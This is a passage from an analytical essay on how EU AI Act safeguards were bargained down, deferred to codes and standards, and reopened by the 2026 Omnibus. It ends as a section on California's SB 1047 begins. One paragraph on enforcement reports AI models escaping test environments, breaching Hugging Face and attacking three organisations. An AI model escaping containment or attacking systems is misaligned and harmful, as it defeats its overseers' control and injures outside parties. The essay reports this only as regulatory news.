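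Even people who wanted strong rules disagreed about the result. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* counts the mandatory assessment as a win for civil society groups, which had campaigned for it for years. Verfassungsblog criticises the trilogues for letting "the overwhelming majority of private actors off the hook". Both judgements are fair, since the Commission's 2021 draft had no such assessment and Parliament's had a much broader one.

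### The high-risk filter

The Commission originally classed a system as high-risk if its makers intended it for certain purposes in a list of sensitive areas, such as recruitment or education. The Council's 2022 position added a further test, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). In the final *Article 6*, a system on the list is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm". The provider can rely on this exception if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares the ground for an assessment. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

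The provider makes this judgement itself, without needing anyone's approval. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system, and show the reasoning to the authorities on request, according to activeMind.legal. Authorities can investigate if they suspect a mistake and can order the provider to meet the high-risk duties.

Recruitment software shows where the filter works well and where it may not. A tool that copies names, degrees and dates from job applications into a spreadsheet is on the list because people use it in hiring, but it decides nothing. Without a filter, its maker would face the same duties as the maker of a tool that ranks candidates. A third tool might highlight sentences in each application for the recruiter to read first. Its maker will call that preparation, but hurried recruiters may read only those sentences, and the tool will then have shaped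 the decision. Verfassungsblog raises this problem, citing automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine suggests.

The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines interpret the exemption fairly strictly. According to Freshfields, one example they give of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data. When several AI agents work together for a high-risk purpose, only a separable part that does purely procedural or preparatory work can be exempt. The guidelines should help in borderline cases, but the company that benefits from an exemption still makes the first decision. The filter has also not yet been properly tested, because the duties it removes for listed uses do not start until December 2027.

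Registration makes it possible to police the filter, and the 2026 amendment kept it. Verfassungsblog called the final filter a considerable improvement on earlier versions without registration, under which a company could have exempted itself and left almost no trace. Verfassungsblog would have preferred a system in which companies apply for a waiver and wait for an answer. That would shift the burden of delay and doubt from the public to the company, but regulators would need enough staff to answer every application.

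### Targeting or loophole

Defenders of narrowing argue that regulators have limited time and that duties carry fixed costs, which small firms find hardest to bear. They say a law that imposes the same duties on a two-person start-up and OpenAI will either overwhelm the start-up or require too little of OpenAI. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, argues from history that legal systems tend to tolerate some side effects of a new technology early on, to encourage investment, and impose stricter rules once it matures. His example is internet platforms, which lawmakers first shielded from liability and later put under specific obligations. On this view, it is normal for the first law to be narrow. Mantelero is still uneasy about the result and calls for a more coherent approach to assessing effects on rights.

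Critics reply that the exceptions were written to suit the industry. Ponce Del Castillo calls the Act a "deregulatory regulation". Verfassungsblog objects that the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must document it but has no duty to reduce its risks, even though thousands of companies may build on it. AlgorithmWatch welcomes lawmakers' decision not to leave large models to self-regulation, but calls the duties "rather minimal" and suspects that the drama of the final week made them look like a bigger concession than they were.

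One way to decide between these verdicts is to ask who applies the limit and whether anyone else can check it. The computing threshold does well because the developer reports a number it cannot reinterpret. The threshold is imprecise, but a company would have to lie to get around it. The filter does worse because a company can sincerely convince itself that its product only prepares a decision. The impact assessment falls in between. It is fairly clear who must do one, but the content depends on how seriously the deployer takes it.

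A high threshold is usually the least damaging concession for a frontier-risk provision, as long as someone keeps the threshold up to date. It exempts opponents that contribute little to catastrophic risk and still covers the main targets. Giving up independent testing or a condition of release does far more damage, because the companies still covered are the ones whose models need those safeguards.

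## Deferral: codes, standards and promised follow-up laws

The trilogue dropped Parliament's demand that independent experts evaluate the largest models, but a version of it returned within a year in a code of practice that no parliament voted on. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models and reduce the risks, but gives little detail on how. The negotiators left that detail to the code, which experts would write after the law had passed.

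Negotiators tend to defer when they agree that there should be a duty but disagree about what it should require. Each side can accept leaving the details open because it hopes to do better later. In the December 2023 negotiations on the EU AI Act, the European Parliament's team got binding rules for models, and the governments that had defended their start-ups could expect companies to have a say in what the rules meant. The negotiators did not have to settle how long an outside tester should have with a model.

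Legislators also have better reasons to defer, since safety tests are technical and soon go out of date. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can arrange updates to a code without a new law.

But deferral also changes who bargains. Members of Parliament and ministers no longer vote on the text, while companies that could only lobby the trilogue from outside now submit comments and attend workshops as recognised participants. Press attention is likely to fade once the law has passed.

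### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Office chose 13 experts to draft the Code, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs, partly because they had no financial interests. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. They divided the work among four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By the end, more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

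All registered participants could join the working group discussions, and developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offered further workshops to developers and national governments, and mentioned plans for more with civil society groups and firms that build on others' models. Consulting developers separately makes sense because they know how testing works and what it costs. They also had leverage that campaigners lacked, since the Code was voluntary and would have been of little use if the main developers had refused to sign.

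The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The experts started in October 2024, published drafts in November, December and March, and delivered the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties began.

### What changed between the drafts

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
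| Risks every signatory must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Same, but automated AI research becomes part of loss of human oversight | Discrimination moves to an optional list | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Only under set conditions | Narrowed again, with a grace period to November 2025 | Required, except for models no riskier than a comparable earlier one, or if the company finds no qualified testers |
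| Privacy and other risks to fundamental rights | Companies may add them | Companies must consider them | Optional list | Companies must consider them, and judge which are systemic |

The chairs explained many of their changes in boxes under the text, so the second draft is better evidence of influence than any lobbying register. On outside testing, they wrote that developers thought there were too few qualified testers, feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" and considered such tests potentially unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The chairs kept the commitment but limited it to certain cases. Developers could use their own staff if a good-faith search found nobody qualified, and could reject the testers' advice if they recorded the disagreement. The chairs also added criteria for independence and required developers to let testers report their results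 freely. But the boxes are the chairs' own account and seldom identify who made which comment.

The same fear of pre-approval changed the reporting rules. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), developers would have had to send the AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. In the second draft, the report was due by the time of release, and the chairs only encouraged developers to send it two weeks earlier. The trilogue had already dropped the condition Parliament wanted to place on releasing models, and developers were watching for its return.

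The second draft also contained performance indicators. For example, outside researchers were to get access to a released model within 30 days of asking, and could publish their findings after 60 days' notice. The third draft dropped the indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect them in the final Code, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results, which lets companies choose their methods. That flexibility is reasonable when testing methods change every few months, but anyone can check whether a researcher got access within 30 days, whereas "sufficient access" is open to dispute. The final Code cut detail again, this time on what companies' risk frameworks should contain, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission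 publishes its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

Protection against discrimination lost the most. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had asked the drafters to widen the first draft's entry on discrimination by removing the words "large-scale" (CDT 2024). The second draft kept those words and excluded deliberate misuse, and the third made the whole entry optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes this to a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk is systemic only if a model's unusually advanced capabilities cause it. Discrimination does not qualify on that reading, because even a mediocre model can discriminate against job applicants. CDT replies that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples. Both readings have some support in the text, so the experts were settling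 a question that the legislators had left open.

In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society participants pointed out that making some risks optional meant outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had selected, and developers could withhold information about the rest from firms building on their models.

Frontier risks fared much better, with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control staying on the mandatory list from the first draft to the last. One likely reason is that several large developers already had policies on such risks, so agreeing to assess them was a relatively small concession. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, objected to the selected risks in its response, *EU AI Act*, and said it had raised the same concerns about the first draft. The drafters had also asked how to treat sexual images made without consent. They put such images on the second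 draft's list of risks for consideration, and lawmakers later banned the apps that make them.

Developers may also have had an advantage at the end of drafting. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*, a group of members of Parliament including Axel Voss, a German conservative, complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. They also argued that the Code narrowed the Act. CCIA Europe, an industry association, complained instead that the Code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

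### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also includes Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the start-ups whose governments had opposed binding rules, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

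Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind any company with a model in scope, whether or not it signed.

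### What enforcement adds

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) still describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's preferred first tool.

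The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. If he is right, the voluntary Code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

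The AI Office faced a harder case that summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. External evaluation appears in the Code but not in Article 55.

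In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code cannot settle this, because it only describes ways of meeting duties that the Act imposes. Its second draft would have had signatories assess risks before and during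 training, and before using a model internally, but they would face no fine for breaking a commitment that goes beyond the Act.

Enforcement also depends on staff and on willingness to withstand political pressure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, with 38 on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Soares also reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, expects the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years.

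### Standards that came late

The Act's duties on high-risk systems rely on technical standards. The maker of a hiring tool must give it an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and a standard is supposed to specify how to measure that. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

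Standards bodies work slowly because committees of experts from many countries have to reach consensus. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favours large firms over campaign groups. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, objects to regulating AI much as the EU regulates toys and lifts, an approach that hands critical regulatory tasks to the companies themselves without adequate oversight.

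The delay made the duties easier to oppose. Without standards, a company has to guess what "appropriate" means and may have to redo the work once they appear. It can truthfully cite this when it asks for more time, and the safeguard's defenders have trouble answering because they had accepted that standards would supply the detail. Opponents no longer need to argue that hiring software should go untested. I know of no evidence that anyone stalled the standards on purpose, but companies that disliked the duties had little reason to hurry.

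The Act allowed the Commission to write common specifications itself once the standards failed to arrive, but lawmakers postponed the duties instead. Late standards could also become a problem for general-purpose models, because the Code is only a temporary substitute for formal standards, which datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, expects from August 2027. Companies can rely on the Code in the meantime, whereas makers of high-risk systems had no temporary substitute.

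### A law that never came

The AI Act contains almost nothing on compensation for people harmed by AI. In 2020, Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, under which victims would not have to prove fault (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The Commission proposed something weaker in a separate bill in September 2022. Victims would still generally have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered developers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, 2025). These provisions would have helped, for example, a rejected job applicant who suspects a hiring tool of bias but cannot see how it scored her.

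While the AI Act was under negotiation, its supporters could refer questions about victims to this companion bill. But negotiators could not easily trade a clause in one bill for a clause in another that had barely started, and once the Act passed, liability could no longer be added to the deal. Euronews reported that the liability bill had made no significant progress since 2022. Voss, who led Parliament's work on it, started only in February 2025.

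That same month the Commission put the bill on its list of planned withdrawals, explaining that there was "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the bill's prospects were already poor. Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake". Parliament's consumer protection committee voted to keep working on the bill, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations* (2025), but it could not stop the Commission from withdrawing its own proposal.

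Virkkunen later argued that the directive would have led countries to "apply the rules in different ways". That is true of directives in general, because each country writes them into its own law, and the Commission itself had chosen that form. The Commission formally withdrew the bill on 6 October 2025, before the full Parliament or the Council had voted on it. Victims can still use the EU's revised product liability rules of 2024 when software injures people or damages property, but those rules do not cover discrimination.

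### When deferral preserved the safeguard

| | Code of Practice | High-risk standards | Liability directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty in the adopted law | Yes | Yes, but lawmakers moved its start date | No |
| Body responsible for the follow-up | AI Office, with 13 experts | CEN and CENELEC | Parliament and Council |
| Deadline | May 2025; finished in July | April 2025; missed | None |
| Fallback | The Commission could write common rules | The Commission could write specifications; lawmakers chose delay | None |
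| Result | Duties began on time, with softer terms than first drafted | Duties delayed | Safeguard lost |

The binding duty seems to matter most. Developers could weaken the Code draft by draft, but Article 55 would apply to them whether or not they signed. Without a Code, they would have had less guidance on how to comply, so they had a reason to want the Code finished. Opponents of the liability directive had no such reason, because they wanted no text at all.

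Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of other differences. The Code covered a few dozen companies at most, while the high-risk duties cover thousands, many of them small, and delay is easier to defend on behalf of small firms. The liability bill also faced a Commission that had become keener on cutting rules.

The standards are the difficult case because they formally had all four features. Their fallback depended on the Commission deciding to write the specifications, which was a large technical job. Postponement was less work, and companies were asking for it.

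## Reopening adopted rules: the 2026 AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start, the Commission proposed postponing them. It presented the bill, the AI Omnibus, as simplification. The bill also reopened clauses that negotiators had settled in December 2023. EU leaders had been pressing the institutions since October 2024 to act on a report about European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister.

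If negotiations had failed in 2023, the EU would have had no AI Act, which would mainly have hurt people who wanted safeguards. Failure in 2026 would have left the Act unchanged, and companies would have had to meet its high-risk duties from 2 August without the technical standards meant to explain them. Defenders of the Act could in principle have kept every clause by refusing to agree, but they lacked the votes in Parliament, and in February the governments told the Council Presidency that they wanted a quick deal.

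### Eight months from proposal to law

Outsiders rarely see a four-column document during negotiations, but the German news service Table.Briefings published this one. It was attached to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a restricted note that the ambassadors received in April, and it is the best evidence of what each side wanted.

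The ambassadors approved the Council's mandate on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the first trilogue took place the same day. The politicians set out their priorities and told staff to work on the whole bill. By 17 April staff had provisionally agreed on most of it.

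Negotiators had five points left to settle at the second trilogue, in Strasbourg on 28 April: the new ban on nudifier apps, the treatment of AI inside products, the division of enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, the deadline for developers to mark the output of existing AI generators as AI-made, and the deadline for governments to open "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision. The talks collapsed after 12 hours over the Act's overlap with product laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments*). The negotiators tried again the following week and reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*).

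Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. The Council had approved it by 29 June, when EUbusiness published *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

### What happened to each clause

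The last column follows the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Clause | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Council, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | Flexible, but no later than December 2027 (stand-alone systems) and August 2028 (products) | Same latest dates | Same latest dates | Fixed at those dates |
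| AI inside products | Stays under the Act | All twelve product laws move out | Stays under the Act | Machinery moves out, eleven stay |
| Public registration of self-exempted systems | Abolish | Keep, with a shorter form | Keep, with a shorter form | Kept, with a shorter form |
| AI literacy of staff | Governments encourage companies | Companies must support it | Governments encourage companies | Companies must support it |
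| Enforcement when one company makes both the model and the system | AI Office only | AI Office, but national authorities may step in | AI Office only | AI Office only, with exceptions |
| Nudifier apps | No ban | Ban | Ban | Ban from December 2026 |
| Marking AI-made content (systems already on the market) | By February 2027 | By November 2026 | By February 2027 | By December 2026 |

The literacy clause is an exception to the usual pattern, in which final texts end up closer to the Council's version. The Commission and the Council would both have ended the companies' duty and told governments to "encourage" training instead. Parliament kept a duty on companies but removed the requirement to reach a sufficient level of literacy, and staff agreed on nearly the same wording before the politicians met again. Parliament's version is stronger than the Commission's bill but weaker than the 2024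 Act. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law worries in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that people who run AI systems for welfare offices or police forces will lack the skill or confidence to challenge the systems' output.

The Omnibus affects large developers most directly through its changes to enforcement. The Commission already had sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office now also has sole power over most systems that developers build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and over AI inside very large online platforms. Other authorities still oversee AI in products, critical infrastructure and courts, as well as systems provided by police, border agencies or banks. The office can enter a company's premises, order access to a system, and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

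Parliament had wanted national authorities to be able to act when the AI Office did not. Instead, they can only send the office a reasoned request, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. Central enforcement makes sense for a few global companies, which would otherwise face 27 regulators. But if the AI Office is short of staff or afraid of a trade dispute, no other authority can take over.

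### The case for the delay and the case against it

Companies had a good argument for more time because the standards and many national authorities were late. CCIA Europe called the postponement the "bare minimum", as Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* gives the opposing view. The digital rights network asked Parliament and the Council to reject the whole bill. It argues that the Commission should have responded to late standards with guidance, money and faster work. Companies and public bodies already use AI in hiring, policing and public services, and the people affected must now wait longer for protection, 16 months longer for stand-alone systems.

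For some products the delay may turn into an exemption. The high-risk duties don't apply to systems that were on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarified that this covers all copies of the same type and model. If a company sells its first copy of a CV-ranking tool to a private employer in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk duties. ECNL therefore expects providers to rush products out before the deadline. How many products stay exempt depends on what regulators count as a significant change, since few software companies leave a product unchanged for long. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

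The Commission's proposal would have let the duties start earlier if standards and guidance were ready, but Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026), the Commission will have no power to change them. Fixed dates give companies certainty but deny the public the chance of an earlier start. Lawmakers can still change the dates by passing another law, as they did with the old date of 2 August 2026.

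EDRi's larger worry is the precedent. A company that spent heavily in early 2026 to be ready for August got no reward, while a rival that waited saved money, and both will remember that as December 2027 approaches. This is an argument about incentives, since nobody has measured how many companies slowed their preparations.

The way the Commission prepared the bill also favoured people who wanted changes. ECNL complains that the Commission produced no proper assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum, which would have given civil society groups a formal voice, but the Commission had not set it up. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later, 35 organisations and researchers were still asking for a timetable, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* from the Future of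 Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, also criticizes the Omnibus. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

### The fight over industrial AI

The bill nearly failed because of a dispute over an annex to the AI Act that lists product safety laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products under Section A, such as toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties as well as the product law. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, such as aircraft, and the EU is supposed to add similar requirements to those product laws later. Parliament wanted to move all twelve Section A laws to Section B.

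It argued that companies would be regulated twice. The maker of a surgical robot already has to prove under medical device law that the robot is safe, and a second set of documents and checks costs money. DigitalEurope, the technology industry association, said that 95 percent of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized firms and start-ups, which the extra cost would affect most.

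In reply, the final law's preamble states that the Act deals with risks that come from the AI itself, such as unpredictable behaviour, bias and attacks on the model, and that manufacturers may add checks for these risks to the risk files they already keep. Caroli adds that Parliament's plan would have left whole industries in legal uncertainty until the EU had updated each product law. On the available evidence, the overlap is a real burden and a reason to combine the paperwork, which can be done without removing the duties.

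Governments mostly opposed Parliament's plan. On 17 April the Presidency, then held by Cyprus, reported that there was "no support in the Council" for such a radical change. It still prepared concessions, including a narrower definition of a "safety component", which decides when AI in a product counts as high-risk. It also asked the ambassadors how much further they would go if Parliament wanted more, and listed four options:

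| Option | What the Council would offer |
|---|---|
| A | The prepared concessions and nothing more |
| B | The same, plus standards that combine the Act with the product laws |
| C | The same as A, plus a clearer limit on which risks make a product high-risk |
| D | The same as C, plus moving some product laws, for example the one on machinery, to Section B |

The final law contains elements of all four, including the transfer of machinery. So the main concession of 7 May was already in writing eleven days before the failed trilogue.

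That matters for judging Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, who gets much of the credit or blame. In April Merz told German chief executives that he would push to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". German industry had already asked for changes in July 2025, when the heads of Siemens and SAP called in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* for a revision of the Act. In Caroli's account, industry's push was "relentless" and Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission in person. France and Italy adopted the German position between the two trilogues. These three governments had also led the opposition to binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023.

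Other sources support much of this. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter, which summarises reporting by Politico and Euractiv, describes the centre-right in Parliament pressing for the exemption with German backing, against the centre-left and several governments. It also confirms the split in Berlin. The day before the April trilogue, the Social Democrats in the German parliament, Merz's coalition partners, sent their colleagues in Brussels a letter headed "VERY URGENT!", warning that the exemptions would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones. Only Caroli reports that France and Italy changed sides, and she writes that the centre-right "allegedly" took cues from Berlin. Merz's lobbying may have persuaded enough governments to accept option D, or it may have put that option on the list in the first place, but the documents don't show which.

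Caroli also says Parliament's left did not stop the exemption earlier because it was in the minority and chose to use its limited influence on the nudifier ban, which left the right free to pursue its demands for industry. She says the left was counting on the Commission and the governments to refuse to exempt whole industries, which seemed likely until late April. Caroli previously advised Brando Benifei, the Social Democrat who co-led Parliament's work on the original Act, so she knows the people involved well and may share their view of the choice.

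The Council's March mandate also contained a ban, and by mid-April both sides agreed on its scope. If governments wanted the ban anyway, the left may have conceded more than it needed to, which her account doesn't explain. The concessions may have made sense earlier, inside Parliament, before anyone knew what the Council would do.

Machinery still faces some regulation, because the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028 that reflect the Act's own, including the one on incident reporting. This binding instruction with a deadline is better than the empty promise of a later liability law. But if the Commission misses the deadline, nothing in the Omnibus restores the Act's own duties. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, whereas software in a warehouse machine can also set the pace of work and monitor workers.

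The other eleven product laws stay in Section A, but manufacturers covered by them may not have to follow the whole Act. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where they can skip parts of it because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The European consumer organisation BEUC sees this as a back door for further deregulation, according to Köver, in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026). The final law makes such deregulation harder by requiring delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months. The Presidency's April compromise would have let the Commission use implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto.

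### Quiet clauses and a loud one

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers an explanation for why business wins some of these fights and loses others. Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on hostile takeovers, an important subject that voters rarely follow. Politicians gain little by mastering such a subject, so they defer to managers, who know it well and lobby on it constantly. He argues that this deference and lobbying capacity matter more than campaign donations. Once an issue becomes *salient*, meaning that voters are paying attention to it, a politician can win support by opposing business, and the managers' expertise counts for less.

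The nudifier ban looks like a clear case of a scandal leading to legislation. The Commission's November 2025 bill had no such ban. Early in 2026, Grok users made millions of sexual deepfakes within a few days by Köver's account, and thousands by others. By the end of March, both Parliament and the Council had included a ban in their negotiating mandates, and it took effect on 2 December, less than a year after the scandal. The same bill gave makers of hiring and credit-scoring software another 16 months to comply.

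The ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and child sexual abuse material. It applies to the makers of nudifier apps and of image tools with poor safeguards, and to users only if they use a system to create such material. It does not cover cartoonish depictions or medical uses. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance fears that the limit to "identifiable" people will become a loophole.

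Salience probably explains the speed, though other factors contributed. The ban faced weak opposition. It also overlapped with existing rules on online platforms and violence against women, and with national criminal law, so it required less of lawmakers than a wholly new prohibition would have. There was also a reason to delay the high-risk duties that did not depend on public indifference.

That reason looks a little weaker beside the ban, though. From December, makers of image tools must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but no official standard defines those words. Lawmakers accepted that uncertainty for a harm that had made the news, but not for the accuracy of hiring software. They could fairly answer that blocking one kind of image is a much smaller job than running a full risk and quality system. EDRi sees the ban as a headline measure that distracts from the rest of the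 deal.

The duty to register self-exempted systems is a harder test of the theory of quiet politics, which would predict its removal. Few voters are likely to have heard of the duty, and the Commission had sided with the industry associations that wanted it removed. Yet before the April trilogue, staff from Parliament and the Council had agreed to restore it.

ECNL credits civil society groups, which had campaigned on the issue, but campaigners have an interest in claiming victories. National governments had their own reason to keep the duty, because a list of companies that exempt themselves will make it easier for their authorities to find those that do so wrongly. Both mandates justify the duty as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", though Parliament may have copied the wording from the Council, which settled its mandate first. The duty was also easy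 to keep, since it amounts to filling in a form.

The theory therefore needs a small correction. When the public is not watching, organised participants decide, and regulators can be among them. Business did better on the details. On the shorter form, companies no longer have to give their reasons for exempting themselves or list the countries where the system is in use, which was the information outsiders needed most. Regulators can still demand the full assessment, but journalists and researchers cannot.

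Industrial AI is not a clear case either way. It was the most visible dispute to politicians, though probably not to voters. Industry got far less than Parliament had offered in March but more than the Council had wanted to give.

### Why the duties on the largest models kept their dates

Nobody in the Omnibus talks seems to have seriously tried to postpone the duties on systemic-risk models. Linklaters notes that the Commission's original bill proposed no material change for general-purpose models, and the final law did not change Articles 51 to 55. Companies did want a delay. Meta, for example, had asked for a pause in the whole Act.

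One explanation is that the duties had applied since August 2025, and suspending a rule in force attracts more attention than postponing one that has not yet taken effect. But lawmakers could have postponed the Commission's power to fine developers without suspending anything, because it was not due to begin until August 2026.

A better explanation is that developers could not complain of missing guidance, because they had the Code of Practice. The safety duties can be compared with the duty to mark AI-made content, which applies to many of the same companies. The Commission was still drafting the code for marking during the talks and expected to finish only in June. Lawmakers gave systems already on the market four more months to comply with the marking duty, but they gave no extra time for the safety duties, whose code was ready. The comparison is imperfect because marking also affects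 many smaller companies that build image and text tools.

The number and nationality of the regulated firms probably mattered as well. The high-risk duties fall on thousands of European firms, many of them small, with governments to speak for them. The systemic-risk duties fall mostly on a few American companies, and most of the large ones had signed the Code, as had the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Merz was defending machine builders, who benefit if developers must document and test the models that machine builders buy. With no national firm asking for relief from the systemic-risk duties, no government had much reason to use its influence to seek it.

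Public alarm about AI-assisted hacking cannot explain why the bill originally contained no delay to the duties. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, over fears that people would use it to exploit software flaws. Around the time the April trilogue collapsed, Parliament's internal market committee, one of the two committees in charge of the Omnibus, invited the company to a hearing. Mythos may have discouraged anyone from adding a delay at the last minute, but the Commission had left the duties alone five months before the trilogue collapsed, and both mandates dated from March.

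## Veto and second attempt: California and New York

California's government defended the interests of the largest AI developers, which no government had done when the EU reopened the AI Act. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) explained why he had rejected the state's first frontier-risk bill, reminding state senators that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

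Two California bills and one in New York are the clearest test of how frontier-risk provisions fare, because they dealt with little else. The evidence is also better than in Brussels. The California legislature publishes a dated text whenever a bill changes, and committee staff publish an analysis that often quotes letters from both sides. The governor's role is harder to trace because he proposes no amendments in public, so a sponsor has to guess, or find out privately, what he will sign.

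### What SB 1047 required

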